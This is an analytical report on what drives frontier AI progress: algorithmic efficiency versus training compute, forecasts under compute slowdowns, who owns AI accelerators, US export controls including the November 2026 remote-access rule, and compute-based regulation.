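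Hardware could still have mattered to these gains, because reinforcement learning needs accelerators and a reasoning model uses more of them to write long chains of thought before it answers. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using more compute per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the data can't show which change contributed more. Scores on one of its four measures, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, didn't accelerate. That benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has rarely targeted.

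OpenAI's loss has a break in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index does. METR researchers proposed an explanation in December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss. OpenAI's models have differed in how much of their improvement came from this skill and how much from better pretraining. If reasoning kept scores rising while pretraining stalled, and pretraining then drove the gains, a capability index could climb steadily throughout. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its research reports.

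### How analysts measure algorithmic progress

For a fixed set of methods, capability rises along a curve as training compute grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in software by how far this curve shifts. A method that reaches the same capability with a third of the compute is worth a factor of three. The product of this factor and the actual training compute is called effective compute:

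effective compute = algorithmic multiplier × training compute

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three roughly similar estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a set level of performance had halved about every eight months, or improved 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four times a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about three times a year from the falling price of reaching a given benchmark score. Better algorithms lower that price, but so do cheaper hardware and competition among sellers, so they looked only at open models, which many companies can offer at close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Their estimate concerns the cost of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

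*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models and benchmarks on a common scale of ability and difficulty, so that old and new models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Its estimate of about six times a year is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

#### Why some estimates are much higher

Analysts who track the cost of matching an old benchmark score can find it falling by well over a factor of ten a year. Some of that gain comes from developers training towards the benchmark, from test questions leaking into the training data, or from distillation, in which small models learn from the outputs of large ones. Distillation makes it cheap to match an existing model but doesn't lower the cost of building that model in the first place.

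Large gains are possible without hardware growth. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on LessWrong, compares families of models that each used one recipe at several sizes, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, it finds a more than tenfold saving in compute without distillation or synthetic data. That saving built up over several years, so it isn't a yearly rate.

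The size of the training run also affects how important an algorithmic improvement appears, because many improvements save more compute at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

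Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold gains a year come from a calculation like this one, again with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3×10^25. It calculates from the 2025 methods' scaling curve that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10^26 ÷ (3×10^25), or about 3.3, but part of this comes from testing the new methods on a larger run. If the company instead used the 2026 methods to train a small model with 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5×10^25 to match it, a gain of 2.5.

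#### What the rates imply

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so it is natural to divide credit for its growth using logarithms. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold, and training compute accounts for log 5 ÷ log 15, or 59%, of the growth. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

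| Algorithmic gain per year | Compute's share if runs grow 5× a year | Compute's share if runs grow 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 59% | 45% |
| 6× | 47% | 34% |
| 10× | 41% | 28% |

On this accounting, larger training runs have contributed roughly half of the growth in effective compute at the frontier. Their share would fall if runs grew only as fast as chip supply. If a developer's runs hardly grew, nearly all of its growth in effective compute would come from algorithms. Kaplan's account suggests that Anthropic may be closer to that case.

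### Experiments also need compute

Algorithmic progress also requires compute, which the table does not account for. Laboratories find better methods by running experiments, which took up most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all depend on it.

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, describes such experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. The case for them is stronger when a method's benefits depend on scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a laboratory that could run only experiments of 10^20 FLOP would see a 10% saving from mixture-of-experts models and might reasonably drop the idea. The laboratory would need much larger experiments to discover the fourfold saving.

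If finding better algorithms requires more experiments, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in training compute. Hardware growth could then account for much more than half of AI progress, even at a company whose final training runs stay small.

### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this argument into a forecast. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The model has four steps:

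1. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where A is the algorithmic multiplier and C is training compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation: dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
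3. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. With compute growing as fast as it has been, this takes only months.
4. Training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute, so both grow at the same rate, g.

Together these give

growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × g,

where s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, s must have been constant, and capability growth is then proportional to compute growth. If compute goes from growing fourfold a year to growing twofold, which halves its exponential growth rate, the time horizon's doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

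Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms and differ only in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line for each family, with similar slopes over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for models trained on more or less data than was ideal for their size. The corrected slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

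The same data yield an estimate of algorithmic progress, since A must account for any growth that training compute doesn't explain. The estimate is a factor of 3.5 per year, close to the older estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37. With estimates this uncertain, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

#### The forecast

The researchers estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

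The forecast is mainly an illustration, and more than a year has passed since then, so OpenAI's plans may have changed. The result also depends on s staying constant. The fitted lines levelled off slightly for the largest models, and in a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay to week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

Adding researchers to the second step makes little difference. When labour has about twice the weight of compute in producing new algorithms, as estimated for OpenAI, halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simple model. Compute keeps most of its influence because it also contributes directly to progress through training runs.

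Anthropic's disclosure is harder to reconcile with the model. Under the same estimates, with λ/β at about 0.95, capability growth should fall by about half if training runs stop growing while experiments continue to expand. Anthropic's scores showed no such slowdown in 2026, and its AECI rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 179.4 for Fable 5.2. But Anthropic hasn't published how fast its training runs grew, and they may have grown quickly from a low starting point. The model also assumes that the shares of training and experiments stay constant, which would not be true of a company that keeps its runs small while buying many more chips.

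### Two inputs that grew together

The past can't settle how much algorithmic progress depends on compute, because laboratories expanded their compute and their research staff at the same time. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, and its staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI figure that Whitfill and colleagues cite. Suppose algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year. Two opposite explanations fit equally well:

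- **Experiments did all the work.** Algorithmic efficiency grows with the 0.9th power of experimental compute, and 4^0.9 ≈ 3.5.
- **Researchers did all the work.** Algorithmic efficiency grows with the 2.7th power of the number of staff, and 1.6^2.7 ≈ 3.5.

Any mixture of the two explanations also fits. Their predictions differ only when growth in one input changes and growth in the other doesn't. If compute growth fell to twofold a year while hiring continued, algorithms would improve 1.9-fold a year under the first explanation and still 3.5-fold under the second. Effective compute would then grow about 3.7-fold or 7-fold a year, respectively, down from 14-fold.

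More years of data would help little if staff and compute both kept growing at steady rates. Comparing models within one family doesn't help either, because it only shows the effect of larger training runs with fixed algorithms, not how researchers found those algorithms. Better evidence would come from companies whose staff and compute grew at clearly different rates, or from laboratories that deliberately gave some teams less compute than others.

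### Research by AI systems

AI systems that do research could separate research labour from hardware as inputs to progress, because a company could add research labour without hiring anyone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. Kaplan expects research productivity to keep rising, and thinks a developer that places no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any training run.

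AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up progress by a similar amount. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast at a leading laboratory but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour and experiments still have to wait for compute.

Direct evidence is scarce. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

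In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, to offer a different explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, which most people attribute to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic may have made the same change in training a year later. If AI-assisted research were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up again too, though the data for individual companies are sparse and noisy.

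#### Progress with a fixed number of chips

Some researchers expect AI-driven research to accelerate itself even without more hardware, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find further improvements. Davidson describes the condition with a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

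If r is above 1, each round of improvements comes faster than the last. Progress slows if r is below 1, because the growing AI workforce can't fully make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Scale-dependent algorithms lower r, because part of the measured efficiency gain came from increases in training compute that wouldn't happen with a fixed number of chips. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, because companies likely compare their methods every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. In his example, the correction would only reduce the gain from about 3.3 to 2.5. He asks companies to publish the gain at a fixed amount of compute so that the correction can be measured.

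The need for experiments lowers r further. The estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use give an r of about 0.95 when labour and experimental compute grow together. With compute fixed, only labour can grow, and its weight in producing new algorithms is about 0.67. If AI labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, r falls to 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, which is below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. Both figures are rough, and if the 0.95 were 1.5 instead, the result would be just above the threshold.

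## Who has the accelerators and what that means for frontier development

Developers need accelerators both for training runs and for experiments that lead to better methods, so who has the hardware affects who can build frontier models. A few companies dominate every stage, from designing chips to using them.

| Stage | Dominant companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Buyers of nearly all high-bandwidth memory and 80–85% of CoWoS packaging |
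| Manufacture | TSMC | About 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all high-bandwidth memory |
| Ownership | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of AI computing power |
| Frontier development | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | About 38% of AI computing power in service |

The memory and packaging shares come from Epoch AI's data on chip components, and TSMC's share comes from CNAS. The last row is the five developers' estimated use at the end of 2025 divided by the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in service, a figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

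During a shortage, money alone doesn't secure chips. CNAS cites reports that TSMC turned down Nvidia's and Broadcom's requests for extra capacity. TSMC also reserves production for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when they pay less. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. A new developer has to compete for the remaining chips or rent from a company that already has them.

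### Who owns the hardware

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers about 500 clusters from 2019 to March 2025. Over that period, companies' share of the clusters' total computing power rose from 40% to 80%. The United States hosted about 75% of that power and China about 15%.

Newer estimates are based on chip sales, so they include chips in unannounced clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. longform.social, reporting the same data, puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. Epoch AI found that these five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

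Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. China's share would be about 8% with the median estimate included and about 13% with the upper one. A separate estimate, based on customs records, is that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Trade records also provide some of the best evidence of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

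All these data sets have gaps:

- The 2025 clusters represent only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They include about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, so a few additions could change the shares noticeably. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.
- Sales data count chips on delivery, which may be to a server assembler rather than the final owner, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes.
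- Ownership data don't show who uses the chips. They credit a cloud company with everything it rents out, and they miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The laboratories that rent

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity that five developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

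| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

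The intervals overlap too much to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more. Google DeepMind used about a third of the chips Google owned, because roughly half of Google's computing power goes to its cloud business and some of the rest runs products such as advertising.

More than half of the world's AI computing power was therefore used for other work, such as recommending videos or running smaller developers' models. The leading laboratories can grow faster than total supply by taking over some of that capacity, but not for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and more than 80% in five.

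#### Anthropic's supply agreements

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, which planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic gets its hardware from several suppliers:

- Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. An agreement from April 2026 aims to bring another gigawatt of Trainium chips into service during the year.
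- Google and Broadcom will supply several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, in what daily.dev describes as Anthropic's largest compute commitment at the time.
- SpaceXAI rents Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.
- CoreWeave, a specialised cloud company, joined the list in April 2026.

If the whole $15 billion were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The real price is lower because the deal includes part of a second site, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. The deal also shows that owning hardware doesn't guarantee a leading position. SpaceXAI owned one of the world's largest training sites and chose to rent it to a competitor.

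Using three families of chips gives Anthropic more suppliers, but its engineers have to make their software run well on all three. It also makes the company dependent on Google and SpaceXAI, which develop competing models.

### Which advantages of size come from synchronous training

A developer that wants to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in three months needs about 32,000 H100s, at 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s each. The chips have to share a network that can combine gradients every few seconds, so the developer can't use 32,000 chips scattered among dozens of small data centres. This favours companies that build large sites, but a developer can also rent a whole cluster, as Anthropic does.

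Large owners also need to keep a smaller share of their servers as spares. Suppose 2.3 of every 1,000 servers fail each day, which was the rate of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and each failed server takes a day to repair. To have enough spares on 99% of days, a cluster of 250 servers needs three, or 1.2% of its size, while a cluster of 4,000 needs 17, or 0.4%. This difference is too small to keep anyone out of the market.

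Engineering skill saves more money on larger training runs. At a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, a 10% speedup, close to the best result Meta got from its own communication software, would save $14 million on a run of 10^26 FLOP, enough to pay for a team of specialists. On a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, it would save about half a million dollars. Smaller developers can narrow the gap with larger companies by using free software such as Nvidia's Megatron Core and adopting methods those companies publish.

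Other features of synchronous training reduce the benefit of having more chips. Larger jobs use each chip less efficiently and fail more often, and the useful batch size limits how many chips can work on one model. A company with a million accelerators therefore can't train a given model ten times as fast as a company with 100,000. Its main advantage is that it can run many experiments, train several models and serve customers at the same time, which doesn't require putting all its chips in one synchronised cluster.

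### Export controls from link speed to remote access

US export controls can help test how much hardware access matters, because they limit one group of developers and not others. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the rules as expanding unevenly but steadily since October 2022. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export office.

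The 2022 rule restricted chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. It targeted large synchronised clusters, since a chip working alone doesn't need fast links to others. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links. DeepSeek used this chip to train V3.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and set limits based on arithmetic speed. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but faster memory, so it was poor at training and good at generating text. The 2023 changes also extended licence requirements for chip-making equipment to 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. After Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, another round of controls effectively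 closed the Chinese market to memory suppliers.

The United States then tightened some export controls and loosened others. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Tighter controls on the H20 interrupted Nvidia's official sales to China. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the more powerful H200 with case-by-case review. The conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there and safeguards against unauthorised remote use, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Uncertainty still stalled sales, and in March Nvidia moved the H200 production capacity to its Rubin chips, according to CNAS.

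Chinese companies could also use chips outside China. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Quartz (2026) reports that this requirement dated from 2023, and that it was unclear whether Chinese companies had been buying chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. Renting chips from a foreign data centre generally remained legal.

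#### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on physical shipments. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US companies. The rule also formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

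"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit width of its numbers. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In three months, those chips could perform about 2.4×10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek used 2.7 times as many chips to train V3.

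The limit counts data centres together if a network lets them share work as a single system, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by spreading a synchronous run over several connected sites. The limit appears to allow small amounts of compute in many unconnected data centres, which could serve customers or generate samples for reinforcement learning. If so, it restricts large training runs much more than the use of finished models.

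The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so evidence of its effects is thin. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's findings, reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. SemiAnalysis says Chinese laboratories may move training into China and run their models overseas. It also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If the chips were all H100s and the figure includes all the power their data centres use, that would be about 1.1 million chips, which is within the range Epoch AI estimates for smuggled chips.

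### What Chinese laboratories achieved with less hardware

At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned about a million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips, while OpenAI alone used 1.7 million. China's own production can't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to make chips worth 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest accelerator has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100.

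Even that output depends on foreign parts. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Software is another weakness. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

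It is unclear how much training developers have done on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for these chips, and Reuters reported that some of the model's training ran on them. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that this could mean pretraining, which takes a lot of compute, or only the lighter training that follows. Huawei didn't specify which in its statement.

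Despite these limits, Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. In 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by about four months. The gap is six to seven months in cyber skills, where GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, leads the open-weight models.

A rough calculation suggests that these gaps are smaller than the difference in hardware would predict. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from larger runs and threefold from better algorithms), a developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the training compute should be about ten months behind. A gap of four to seven months corresponds to a 2.5-fold to fivefold difference in effective compute. Several explanations are possible:

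- Chinese developers may use their hardware more efficiently, as DeepSeek did with V3.
- They may have more hardware than the ownership data show, through smuggling and overseas rental.
- They may use distillation to learn from leading US models.
- Their models may score better on benchmarks than they perform in practice.

Differences in revenue also make it hard to isolate the effect of hardware in this comparison. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they could not buy as many chips even without export controls. But the controls may have reduced that revenue by leaving the companies with fewer chips to serve customers.

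#### Moonshot's expectation

The most direct evidence that chips determine the pace of development comes from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

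Releasing a model every year instead of every six months raises the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six. If each new Moonshot model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before, the company's average gap would grow by about three months, and by more if less hardware also made each model weaker. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap for Chinese models could reach nine months.

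Moonshot is forecasting the effects of a complete cut-off, and the effects of the chip rule will be hard to separate from those of the simultaneous US campaign against copying from leading models. But Moonshot knows its own bottlenecks better than outsiders do. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027 while US releases don't, that will be stronger evidence than anything from the first four years of controls, when Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad.

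The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping strict controls on the H200, because exporting 3 million of them in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Production figures support this, since 3 million H200s have more than three times the combined arithmetic speed of the chips Huawei is expected to make that year. It is less certain that the exports would have closed the gap between models, which also depends on revenue, data and research skill.

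### Whether smaller training runs lower the barriers

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes frontier training look surprisingly affordable. At $2–3 per GPU-hour and 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per GPU, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $140–210 million. Many companies and most governments of wealthy countries could pay that.

Chinese developers could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run on domestic hardware. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. At the same useful speed per H100-equivalent, it could finish the run in about five weeks. If weaker software halved that speed, the run would take about ten weeks.

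But the final run is a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for roughly 50 to 70 runs of this size. Most of its compute goes to research and development, and much of the rest goes to serving customers. A newcomer that could afford only the final run would have to know in advance which methods to use.

Published research, departing employees and leaked methods could supply some of that knowledge. They would help a company more with reaching last year's frontier than with staying at the current one.

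Small models may also depend on larger ones. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models but not necessarily the strongest, Fable and Mythos. He suggests that one of the smaller models may have learned partly from Mythos. If so, that model's training compute understates what a developer without a model like Mythos would need to build it.

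Nesov also estimates the compute needed to match Fable 5, released in June. If training Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient (both guesses), a competitor would now need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. If efficiency continues to improve threefold a year, matching Fable 5 would take about 3×10^25 FLOP a year later.

Low training compute makes it easier to follow the frontier than to lead it. A company that wants to lead still needs enough hardware to find new methods and enough customers to pay for that hardware.

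### Universities and public computing programmes

In 2019, government and academic institutions owned about 60% of the computing power across the systems covered by *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and the leading system was Summit, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By 2025, these institutions' share had fallen to about 15%. Each year, the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold, while the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold.

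The main US programme for academic access, the National AI Research Resource, received $30 million for fiscal year 2026. CNAS compares this with the largest cloud companies' planned capital spending of about $690 billion, or $23,000 for every dollar the programme received. At $2–3 per GPU-hour, the programme's entire budget would buy 1.4–2.2×10^25 FLOP, about half of what Meta used for Llama 3 405B. CNAS wants Congress to increase the funding because the chip shortage has raised prices. Renting an H100 cost more in May 2026 than it had several years earlier.

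University researchers can still study small models, analyse open-weight ones and develop new algorithms, but they can't easily test whether a method that works on a small model also works at frontier scale.

### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, while California's and New York's laws set the threshold at 10^26. That higher threshold would exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

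Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind explained in 2025 why compute was becoming a less reliable measure of a model's capability. Reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than pretraining with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, probably with less than 10% more training compute. A model can also learn from a larger one whose compute doesn't count under the rules, and tools such as web search make a finished model more capable without further training.

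Compute still has practical advantages as a first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. Benchmarks can measure capability more directly, but only once the model exists. One proposal is to combine compute with such tests, and another is to regulate organisations rather than individual models. The spending figures support the second proposal, because Anthropic's total compute bill is much harder to overlook than any single training run and also covers the experiments that model thresholds leave out.

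International agreements are harder to enforce, because enforcement would require detecting training that a government or company wants to hide. The commenter backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances and monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner than expected under the plan. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would then be easier and a pause in development couldn't last as long.

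Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. But the hardware requirement is already modest. About 7,900 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, and a data centre for them would draw around 11 megawatts, while the largest AI sites draw gigawatts. Inspectors would have to monitor many ordinary-sized data centres, and smaller ones too as algorithms became more efficient. An agreement could still limit the large-scale experiments that advance the frontier, since those need far more hardware than one training run.
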